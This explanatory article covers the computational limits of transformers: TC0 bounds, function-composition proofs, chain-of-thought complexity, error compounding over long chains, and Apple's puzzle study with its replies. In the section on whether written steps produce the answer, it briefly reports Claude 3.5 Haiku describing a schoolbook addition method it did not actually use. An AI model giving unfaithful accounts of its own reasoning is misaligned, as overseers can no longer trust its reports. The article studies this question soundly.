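A transformer as deep as K2-Horizon could therefore follow 16,384 swaps in a single pass, instead of 61. To follow enough swaps to fill its whole context window, it would need about 20 more layers, at least with this method. So the limit may matter for very long texts, but it cannot explain a failure on fifty swaps.

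These results describe what a network of a given design could compute with the best possible weights (its expressivity), whether or not training finds those weights. The construction also idealises attention slightly by letting each position attend only to the positions with the highest score.

In another version, the same 8 layers run ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, followed by 9 final layers. One set of weights then works for any input length, as long as the network can run for longer on longer inputs. Depth that grows with log n is probably still not enough for the hardest problems in P, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit from its description. It would be enough only if a very wide range of sequential computations could be made parallel, which few theorists expect.

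The same doubling trick works for chains of deduction. Suppose a text lists n statements and which of them follow directly from which others, and the network must determine whether one particular statement leads to another. It can first find all the pairs linked by at most one step, then by at most two, four, eight and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does this in 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, or 32 layers for 128 statements. They describe the sizes that an 80-layer model could handle as practically unbounded. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, more than two million for 128 statements, so the context window would be the obstacle rather than depth.

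Trained networks seem to learn the pairing method. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, and measured how many rearrangements each could track with at least 95% accuracy. For the best model at each depth, doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. Increasing the width helped far less, and among six-layer models, doubling it added only about seven rearrangements.

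Li and colleagues trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements and tested at which layer the correct order could be read from the models' internal vectors. The part of the sequence already solved roughly doubled from layer to layer, as it should under pairing. If the models had followed the cups step by step, it would have grown by only one position per layer. Some models also used a shortcut. They first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used something like pairing for the rest. Whether a model learned this shortcut could depend only on the order of its training examples.

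Nearly all of these models were accurate up to about the length they had trained on, but accuracy fell steeply beyond it. The models that paired without the shortcut usually stayed accurate at greater lengths. A drop just past 100 rearrangements is hard to attribute to the TC0 limit, because where it occurs depends on the training data. It looks much more like a failure to learn a general method, although such a method exists. These were small models trained only on this task, so the experiments don't show whether large models do the same when they read a story or a program.

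### Finding a grandmother in one layer

Another kind of proof is based on how much information attention can move. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou used it in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) to study function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. For example, finding John's maternal grandmother in a family history requires looking up his mother, Helen, and then Helen's mother.

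In the thought experiment, Grace has a list of the mothers of n people, and Faye has a list of the mothers of those mothers. Xavier has to name John's grandmother. All three know that the question is about John, and Grace and Faye may each send Xavier a message but may not talk to each other. Grace only has to send the name of John's mother, Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the name that matters, so her message has to cover her entire list.

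If each entry can be any of n names, there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n·log₂(n) bits to tell them all apart. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two different lists must produce the same message. Whenever the question leads to an entry where the two lists differ, Xavier will be wrong about one of them.

A single attention layer leaves the model in Xavier's position. What reaches the position of the question is a weighted average over the whole text. Faye's part of the text contributes d numbers to each attention head, plus one more for its total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, that makes H(d + 1)p bits, however long her list is. One layer must therefore fail on some inputs if

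H(d + 1)p < n·log₂(n).

A layer with 64 heads that each pass on 128 numbers of 16 bits can carry 132,096 bits from Faye's list, while a list of 10,000 names needs 132,877. So the limit sets in at just under 10,000 names. Peng and colleagues also give a minimum error rate for random lists and questions, which for this layer is about 0.2% at 10,000 names and about 31% at 100,000.

The proof doesn't apply to models with a second layer. Once "Helen" has reached the position of the question, the next layer can look her up. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin in a single pass. Peng and colleagues suspected that the weakness also affects deeper models and offered it as one cause of hallucinations, meaning answers that conflict with the training data or the prompt. Their evidence was a handful of wrong answers from models of the time, and they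 call it anecdotal.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to several layers. They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a small transformer can do it. The hard prompts list the functions in an awkward order, with the one needed last at the beginning. In a model that generates text, information flows only forwards, so the positions that hold the last function cannot take in any of the results that come later. A transformer that can also pass information backwards needs only about log₂(L) layers.

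Pairing helps with the cups because a rearrangement of five cups fits into 7 bits. It does not help the generating model here, because each of these functions is a huge table, and merging two of them would require moving a whole table at once.

This was the first limit on transformers of several layers that did not depend on an unproved conjecture. That makes it important as mathematics, but it does not apply to any actual prompt. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256. For layers of the size in the grandmother example, Hdp is 131,072, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 131,072²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10¹³¹⁰. Each further layer divides the exponent by 16.

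### The unproved assumptions, and October 2026

Every single pass provably stays inside TC0, but concluding that a single pass cannot do a particular task usually requires assuming that the task lies outside TC0. The table shows which assumption each conclusion needs. NL is the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n by a machine that may guess, where one correct series of guesses is enough. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

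| Task | Unproved assumption | When the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Following five cups | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Beyond some unknown length |
| Deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one statement to another | L ≠ NL | Beyond some unknown length |
| Solving systems of linear equations | TC0 ≠ P | Beyond some unknown length |
| Deciding whether a logical formula can be true | TC0 ≠ NP | Beyond some unknown length |
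| Composing two functions in one layer | None | H(d + 1)p < n·log₂(n) |
| Composing L functions in L layers | None | Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)) |

Among the tasks believed to lie outside TC0, the permanent, a certain sum of products over a grid of numbers, is the one for which a limit on a single pass has been proven without relying on a conjecture. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a strict version of TC0, and later proofs place transformers inside that version. A single pass therefore cannot compute the permanent of every grid, though again this holds only beyond some unknown size.

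All of these results also concern the worst case, so a model counts as failing if it gets even one input of a given length wrong. Except where a theorem gives an error rate, as Peng and colleagues' does, a model could be right nearly all the time without contradicting them.

In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one of the best-known conjectures in this field, the exponential time hypothesis. The proof checker Lean has confirmed OpenAI's refutation, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* ("OpenAI has published a proof refuting the exponential time hypothesis"). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Chen, Rothblum and colleagues, in *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*, describe it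 as a strengthening of the conjecture that P and NP are different. A stronger version, SETH, implies the original hypothesis, so it has been refuted too.

None of the limits in the table depends on either hypothesis. Refuting a stronger conjecture also does not refute a weaker one. As Root.cz points out, the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it does not settle whether P equals NP. It also does not show that TC0 equals NC1.

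The transformer results that did rest on the refuted hypotheses were about speed. Theorists used SETH to estimate exactly how much time it takes to solve problems already known to be in P, as the University of Washington's *CSE599 Spring 2024 Notes* (2024) explain. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song used it to argue that when the numbers in the queries and keys are large, no algorithm can closely approximate attention in much less than quadratic time, in which doubling the text quadruples the work. Their argument loses its support without SETH, but it concerned how long a pass takes rather than what it can compute.

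The refutation is still a reason for some caution about the assumptions in the table. According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies relied on the exponential time hypothesis. It lasted about 25 years, although Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted it in public. The belief that TC0 and NC1 differ likewise rests largely on nobody having found a constant-depth method for problems like the cups. In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested using transformers to look for one. If a transformer trained on such a problem then solved much harder cases perfectly, that would be weak evidence that the problem is in TC0. The models that Li and colleagues trained provided no such evidence.

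## What written reasoning steps add

The TC0 limit applies to any fixed number of passes through the network, but a chain of thought lets the number of passes grow with the size of the problem.

### The cups, one swap at a time

In the five-cup example, the model now writes the order of the cups after every swap instead of answering at once, using one token for each of the 120 possible orders. To write the next token, it needs only the last order it wrote and the next swap in the list. There are 10 ways to swap two of five cups, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. The model does the same small task in each pass, however long the list is.

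Within a pass, results move only upwards, from one layer to the next. Writing helps because only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the first, where the next pass begins. A 61-layer network like K2-Horizon can therefore carry out a computation 61,000 layers deep by writing 1,000 tokens. If every swap and every order takes one token, the context window has room for about 256,000 swaps, compared with 16,384 for the pairing method in a single pass.

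The tricky part is finding the next swap in the list. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer can do this. Attention computes averages, so a count of 7 comes out as a fraction, such as 7/20 at one position and 7/31 at another. The construction scales the vector (x, y, −x, −y) to length 1. The pairs (7/20, 1/20) and (7/31, 1/31) differ only in scale, so they produce the same vector, and attention can match the two positions.

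### What each number of steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal write t(n) for the number of intermediate tokens that a model may write on an input of length n, and CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

and that

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME~(t(n)² + n²).

The sign ⊆ means the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. SPACE(s) is the set it can solve with about s cells of memory. The tilde means the formula leaves out factors of log n.

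So with t written tokens, a transformer can simulate at least t steps of a Turing machine. The upper limits come from having a Turing machine simulate the transformer. It has to simulate n + t(n) passes, each looking back over at most n + t(n) positions, which gives the squared terms. To save memory, it can store only the written tokens and recompute everything else as needed.

If t(n) is a polynomial, so is t(n)² + n². The lower and upper bounds are then both P, so transformers with a polynomial number of steps solve exactly the problems in P.

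| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Adding two long numbers |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | – |
| About n | At least everything a Turing machine solves in about n steps | Following five cups |
| About n² | At least everything a Turing machine solves in about n² steps | Deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one statement to another |
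| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P | Solving systems of linear equations |

For a logarithmic number of steps, Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that the model stays within L. Kolaitis and Sengupta report the sharper result in the table, which follows from counting the possible chains. A model that chooses from 250,624 tokens at each of log₂(n) steps can write only about n¹⁸ different chains. This number is polynomial, so a constant-depth circuit can examine all the chains in parallel and pick the one the model would have written. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out that a problem outside TC0 therefore needs a chain that grows faster than log n.

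These proofs overcome the fixed-depth objection for models that write steps, but only in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal idealise attention, slightly change how the network normalises its vectors, and choose the weights by hand. They add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes would often take too much computation to be practical.

### A text that serves as a tape

A Turing machine has a fixed list of internal states and a long tape divided into cells. At each step, it reads the symbol in one cell, and a table of rules determines what symbol it writes there, which state it enters next and whether it moves left or right. A transformer has no tape and cannot erase what it has written, so in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction it writes a log of changes, one token per step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the move.

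To find the symbol in the current cell, the network adds up the moves so far, which gives the machine's position on the tape. Attention then finds the most recent earlier step when the machine was at that cell, and the symbol written at that step is still there. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The moves add up to 1, so the machine is at cell 1. It was last there on its second step, when it wrote B, so it now reads B.

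Transformers are Turing-complete if the chain of reasoning steps can be any length. This means that for any problem a computer program can solve, there are weights with which a transformer solves it. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) credits Pérez and colleagues with the 2021 proof that many later proofs build on. But the early proofs relied on hard attention, in which a position takes in information only from the positions with the highest score. Real models use softmax attention, the exponential formula from the first section, which gives every position at least a little weight and so makes it difficult to pick out one cell of a Turing machine's long tape.

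In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues got around this by imitating a different machine, Marvin Minsky's counter machine. It has a few counters instead of a tape. It can raise or lower each counter and compare it with zero, which is enough to compute anything a Turing machine can. Softmax attention suits this task because it averages over the whole text, which is a good way to compare how often two things occur in it. If the text records as many decreases of a counter as increases, the counter is at zero.

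Counting alone loses the order of the input. Jiang and colleagues showed that their counting programs cannot recognise palindromes unless the network also receives information about the relative positions of tokens. With that information, the construction works for every input, but it can be slow because a counter machine can need far more steps than a Turing machine for the same job.

### The argument from the cost of one pass

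Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a language model cannot carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs in one pass. They estimate that a transformer performs about N²·d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the length of its vectors. The content of the input doesn't change this number. On their computer, a small Llama model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an equation to solve.

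They state as a theorem that a language model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes about n³ operations or more, where n is less than N. As proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, the result that computers can solve strictly more problems when given more time. Their examples include multiplying matrices and checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which by their count means ruling out about 10¹⁷ alternatives.

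One pass takes N²·d operations, but an answer takes many passes. Even if later passes took no more operations than the first, generating T tokens would take T·N²·d. In practice, software stores the keys and values for earlier positions instead of computing them again, so the total is closer to (N + T)²·d, which still grows with T. For an answer of N² tokens, it is roughly N⁴·d, well above the n³ operations claimed to be out of reach.

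The Llama figure works out at about 6.4 billion operations per token, so writing another 10,000 tokens adds at least 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times as many as the model performed on the prompt. More arithmetic does not by itself solve a problem, but Merrill and Sabharwal's construction makes the extra passes useful by turning any algorithm that takes t steps on a Turing machine into a chain of about t tokens.

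The matrix example fails even for a single pass. Two matrices with n = 100 rows and columns contain 20,000 numbers, so the prompt's length N is at least 20,000 tokens and N² is at least 400 million. Multiplying the matrices by the school method takes only n³, or one million, multiplications. N is at least 2n² here, but Sikka and Sikka treat n and N as about equal when they compare n³ with N².

The figure for the 20-city route assumes that the checker goes through every alternative. A method from 1962, which builds up the best routes through larger and larger groups of cities, takes about 420 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. A language model could not write out that many steps within a context window of 512,000 tokens, though it could write a short program that performs them.

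Sikka and Sikka expect reasoning models to have the same limits, but offer this as an intuition to be worked out later. They argue that each pass is still limited to the same amount of computation, and that a single reasoning step may need more. That would be a problem if the step could not be divided further, but Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a division into small enough steps always exists for problems in P.

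Sikka and Sikka also argue that many tasks need far more tokens than a model may write. This is right, and it's the part of the paper worth keeping. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. With 19 disks, that is 524,287 moves, more than K2-Horizon's context window can hold even at one token per move. But any computer with a time limit is restricted in this way, and developers can raise a model's limit by allowing longer answers. Sikka and Sikka grant that several models working together can do more than one. A model that repeatedly reads its own output is doing much the same thing.

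### How many steps a task needs

The token budget limits the length of a chain, so it matters how short a chain can be. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum lengths for four tasks. The simplest is parity, deciding whether a string of N zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. In the obvious chain, the model goes through the string and writes after each digit whether the number of ones so far is "even" or "odd". The paper proves that no chain for parity can be shorter than some fixed fraction of N.

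The proof by Amiri and colleagues assumes an idealised network in which each attention head takes in information from only one position. They show that one can fix part of the input so that the heads attend to it, leaving each written token dependent on only a few of the remaining digits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, also fixing the digits its tokens depend on determines every token and the answer, while other digits are still free to change. But changing any single digit changes the parity, so such a short chain must sometimes give the wrong answer.

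The other results have the same flavour:

- For the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers, the chain must grow at least in proportion to N. The school method takes about N² steps, but a method based on the Fourier transform produces the whole product in about N log N.
- For the median of N numbers, the minimum is again proportional to N.
- For deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another, it is proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

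These bounds need no unproved conjecture, but they assume hard attention. Parity is in TC0, and researchers have constructed softmax transformers that compute it in a single pass, so the bounds don't carry over to real models, which use softmax attention. Still, trained models behave as though a similar bound applied. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 digits and left out some of the written steps. The models succeeded when the chain recorded about every third digit, but not when it skipped more.

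### What training finds

Parity shows the gap between what a network could compute and what it learns. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so computing parity in one pass requires very precise weights, which training does not find in practice for long inputs. When the model writes out steps, each token it writes depends on only a couple of others, which is much easier to learn.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to combine sequences of operations. One of the tasks has 60 possible answers, and constant-depth circuits can solve it perfectly. Without a chain of thought, the models got only about a quarter of the 128-step sequences right, because they had learned only part of the solution.

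Whether a model learns to write useful steps can depend on its training examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task that a one-layer transformer can solve by writing steps, but that no fixed-depth transformer can solve without them if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ. Several ways of writing the steps earn the full reward, including long-winded ones. The paper proves that rewarding only the final answer leads to stepwise reasoning, but "only with the right data".

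More seriously, a chain learned on short problems may not work on longer ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied chains that an idealised learner is guaranteed to extend correctly from short examples to longer ones. With a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of encoding position, such chains solve only problems in TC0. Under these conditions, requiring guaranteed learning removes the advantage that chains have in principle.

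To use the Turing machine's log, the network must find a cell by its position and then find the latest entry for that cell, and neither skill carries over reliably to longer texts. Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. They give every cell its own label, a "signpost" token that the chain repeats whenever it mentions the cell. They also record changes instead of values, for example "0 to 1". If the log contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the network can tell by counting that the cell now holds 1, without knowing which entry came last. They prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, a learner can pick up any computation and extend it to longer inputs.

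In experiments with six-layer models trained on sequences of up to 30 items, signposts kept the models accurate on the cups problem with five objects at up to 1.7 times that length. Recording changes as well helped further. On parity, a log of changes worked at twice the training length, while the ordinary chain failed. Signposts also improved the results of three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion weights when Kraus and colleagues used numbers as labels in the prompt's examples.

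The barrier concerns only a guarantee under an idealised form of learning. It implies that a chain will fail at some greater length but does not specify that length. A real model also has a limited context window, and half as many signposts as the window has tokens would be enough to label everything in it. The practical lesson is mostly about format, since a chain is easier to extend if its steps are numbered.

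### Outputs that no prompt can reach

One recent theorem seems to conflict with Turing-completeness. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that a transformer can produce only a finite number of different texts, however long the prompt and however much time it has. It cannot produce most long texts, whatever the prompt.

The argument begins with prompts of a fixed length. Let ε be the smallest difference between numbers that the network can register, and r the largest size its vectors can have. The network can then distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts of m vectors, each consisting of d numbers. If the model always picks the most probable token, each distinguishable prompt leads to one output, so the same limit applies to the number of outputs. There are |V|ⁿ possible texts of n tokens, where |V| is the size of the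 vocabulary. Once n is large enough for this number to exceed the limit, the share of texts that the model can produce shrinks exponentially as n grows.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze several language models and searched for prompt vectors that made them reproduce a given text exactly. The longest text they could usually reproduce grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, for both book passages and random tokens. The simplest version of the formula overestimated the rate for book passages by a factor of about 8 to 20, and a refined version by a factor of about 5 to 11.

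This is good evidence about how much a vector can hold, but the principle applies to every computer. A deterministic program cannot produce every possible 200-character output from 100-character inputs, because there are far fewer possible inputs than outputs.

The claim about prompts of any length needs a stronger assumption. Meyer and colleagues treat the prompt as a mixture of vectors and assume that the network cannot distinguish two mixtures that are close enough. In a very long text, changing one token alters the mixture too little to affect the output. The network can therefore distinguish only finitely many prompts and produce only finitely many outputs.

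The proofs of Turing-completeness make the opposite assumption. They let the precision of the numbers grow with the length of the text, n, usually in proportion to log n, so that the network can always tell one position from another. Both results are correct, but they describe different machines. An actual model has numbers of fixed precision and a limited window, so strictly speaking it isn't Turing-complete. The same is true of a laptop, because its memory is fixed. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* therefore restates earlier proofs with explicit limits on the running time and memory of the machine that the transformer simulates.

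The finite limit is also far too high to matter. For vectors of 6,144 numbers, the formula gives a limit of more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ tokens, even if ε is as large as r. Meyer and colleagues connect the limit with an experiment in which models that had learned to copy random strings of up to 50 characters suddenly failed on longer ones, but the theorem cannot explain a failure at such lengths. The failure looks more like the problem with learned methods that Kraus and colleagues describe, and copying long strings is one of their standard examples.

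### Whether the written steps produce the answer

All these proofs assume that the model uses what it writes. It might instead reach its answer within a forward pass and write a plausible account of steps it did not use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained its addition by describing the method taught in school.

He and colleagues tested this by comparing how models did when they finished their chains, when meaningless filler replaced the chains and when they had to answer immediately. Their main task was the cups problem restricted to the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, so a guess is right one time in 60, or 1.67%. Small transformers with their chains intact answered correctly every time on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. With the chain replaced, they scored between 1.48% and 1.88%. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer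 scored 71% to 80% with the chain and 1.4% to 1.9% without it.

He and colleagues also proved that no training can prevent this drop on long enough sequences. Like the other results about the cups, this holds if TC0 and NC1 differ. A model that has lost its chain has only a single pass left, which in that case does no better than guessing on these sequences.

They found the same pattern in larger models. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, solved 62% of problems with four rearrangements when it could write out its steps, and no model they tested scored above 3% without written steps. The theorem explains less about these models, which had never learned to do these problems in one pass. Four rearrangements are far too few for depth to be the obstacle, and the models did just as badly without written steps on two related tasks that constant-depth circuits can solve.

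On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, removing the chain cost four open models between 52 and 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition for American school students, it cost Qwen3-32B 82 points. He and colleagues also cut the chain short and shuffled it:

| Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME | Correct answers | Problems with the answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% of the chain | 13.3% | 15.8% |
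| First 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| First 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Accuracy closely follows how often the answer has already appeared in the reasoning chain, so the model's last pass seems mostly to copy it. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model on any benchmark, because the sentence containing the answer was still there. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain.

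This is strong evidence that the models' answers were not fixed before they began to write. It is weaker evidence about the intermediate steps, because deleting a finished chain also deletes the answer it contains. To test whether a particular step mattered, an experimenter would have to change it and let the model continue from there.

Written steps seem to help by more than giving the network extra tokens to compute with. He and colleagues note that filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can bring some of the benefit of a chain on problems that a network can solve in parallel. But the dots are the same whatever the network has worked out, so they allow more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with dots in place of written steps, the dots helped much less, even when they far outnumbered the digits in the input.

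For a long cups problem, the written text has to contain the intermediate results. They need not be in a form that people can read, and the theorems do not require the words to mean what they appear to mean. For a problem that the network can solve in one pass, such as 36 + 59, the text need not contain any intermediate results.

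## Errors over long chains of steps

A chain of thought lets a model do work that a single pass cannot, but every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, has turned this into an argument that language models "are doomed". LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, pictured all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If each new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

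(1 − e)ⁿ.

Yann LeCun argues that the probability that a language model's answer is correct shrinks exponentially as the number of tokens, n, grows, and he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, but had added the condition "assuming independence of errors".

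### A small error rate, repeated

The formula applies to steps of any size, whether a step is a token, a line of algebra or a move in a puzzle.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps all correct | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

At an error rate of 1%, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If the model corrects 99% of its mistakes, only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error (the bottom row), and the model completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time.

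The pessimistic version of the calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that the model never corrects one, and that every token is critical, so a single wrong one ruins the answer. LeCun's definition of e builds in the last two assumptions because it counts only errors that put a correct answer out of reach. If a model writes a wrong line of algebra, notices it and redoes the line, the mistake doesn't count towards e, since the model could still reach a correct answer. e therefore can't be inferred from how often a model writes something false. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats as an empirical question whether the formula fits real systems, particularly those with a verifier, better than a model in which errors are recoverable.

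Error correction slows the decay but doesn't stop it. With an uncorrected error rate of 0.01% per step, a chain of 100,000 steps succeeds only about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun is right that any fixed rate of uncorrected errors eventually makes failure almost certain. To prevent this, error correction has to improve as the chain gets longer, and the argument depends on how much extra work that takes.

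### Slips in writing and faults in learning

The formula also assumes that the model has learned the task and makes only occasional mistakes in carrying it out. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, worry less about such mistakes, because a program that checks each step and backtracks after an error might still get the right answer from the model. They are more concerned that training on next tokens can fail to teach the task at all.

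Their example is a network of points in which several paths lead out from a start point, but only one ends at a given goal. The model is given a list of all the links and has to write out the path to the goal. This is easy to do by working backwards from the goal, since only one path leads there. But next-token training uses a method called teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of each answer and trains it to predict only the next token. Once the model has been given the first step of the path, it can find each later point by following the one link onwards from the current point. It can fit nearly the whole answer without using the goal, which leaves very little training signal for the first step, the only one that requires looking ahead.

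Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat". On a network with five paths, a model that had learned only the shortcut would have to guess the first step. It would guess wrong four times in five, then follow the wrong path without error. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained both transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on this task. Both failed even on new examples of the kind they had trained on. Training the models to predict several future tokens at once, without showing them the start of the answer, solved the problem in some settings.

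No single per-step error rate e describes such a model, because nearly all the error is in one step and the length of the path hardly matters. But the experiment is about models that answer directly. A model with a chain of thought could first write the path backwards and then copy it out in the right order.

### Apple's four puzzles

Tower of Hanoi suits LeCun's formula unusually well because the answer is a long list of moves, and one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. With 10 disks, the puzzle takes at least 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. To have an even chance of getting them all right, a model needs an error rate below 0.07% per move.

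It was one of four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple study of how reasoning models fail. Shojaee, Farajtabar and colleagues chose puzzles partly because they distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although people had done better, which suggested that the older problems might have leaked into the training data.

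- In Tower of Hanoi, the stack has to go from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty square or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
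- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack. The number of moves grows roughly in line with the number of blocks.

The team compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort and a smaller model distilled from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and legal but useless moves did not count as errors.

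On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it. For Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks.

The number of thinking tokens rose as the problems got harder, until shortly before the collapse, and then fell. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

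The team also extracted the candidate solutions that Claude tried while thinking. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. At medium difficulty, it tried wrong solutions first and reached the correct one late. Past the collapse, it found no correct solution and often fixated on an early wrong one.

A constant error rate can't explain this collapse. Claude's thinking mode was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Even if it had succeeded only 95% of the time, its error rate would have been about 0.17% per move, and the formula would predict 66% success with eight disks and 18% with ten. Its actual accuracy was close to zero with eight or more disks. With ten disks it sometimes made more than 100 correct moves, yet with twelve it went wrong before move 50, although the early moves are no harder. In River Crossing with three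 pairs, it typically failed around the fourth move. The number of steps is therefore not the only thing that matters, and the Apple team suggest that models may have seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training.

Random sampling wasn't the main cause either. When the team made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

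The most striking result came when the team added pseudocode for solving the puzzle to the prompt. The models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same point as before. The team concluded that the models have trouble both finding a solution and carrying out logical steps.

A simpler explanation for why the help made no difference on Tower of Hanoi is that the models probably already knew the recursive solution, which is in many textbooks. The Apple team answer that Checker Jumping is less familiar and showed the same pattern. But the pseudocode for Checker Jumping is a backtracking search, which tries moves in turn and backs out of dead ends. Following it by hand can take far more steps than the solution has moves, so the models still had to do the search. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence of a weakness in execution, but it shows little about whether the models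 could have found the method themselves.

### The replies to Apple

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. The paper, written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments and made three main objections.

The first was about the length of the output. A move takes about 10 tokens, so the full solution for 13 disks would need nearly 82,000, more than the models were allowed. In one replication, a model cut its list short and wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An automatic grader would count that as a failure to solve the puzzle.

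The second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models still received a zero for failing to solve it.

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing the 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

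The objection about River Crossing is correct, and the Apple team dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from a revised version of their paper. But the models mostly failed even at solvable sizes, starting from three pairs. The revised version also leaves out towers of more than 12 disks.

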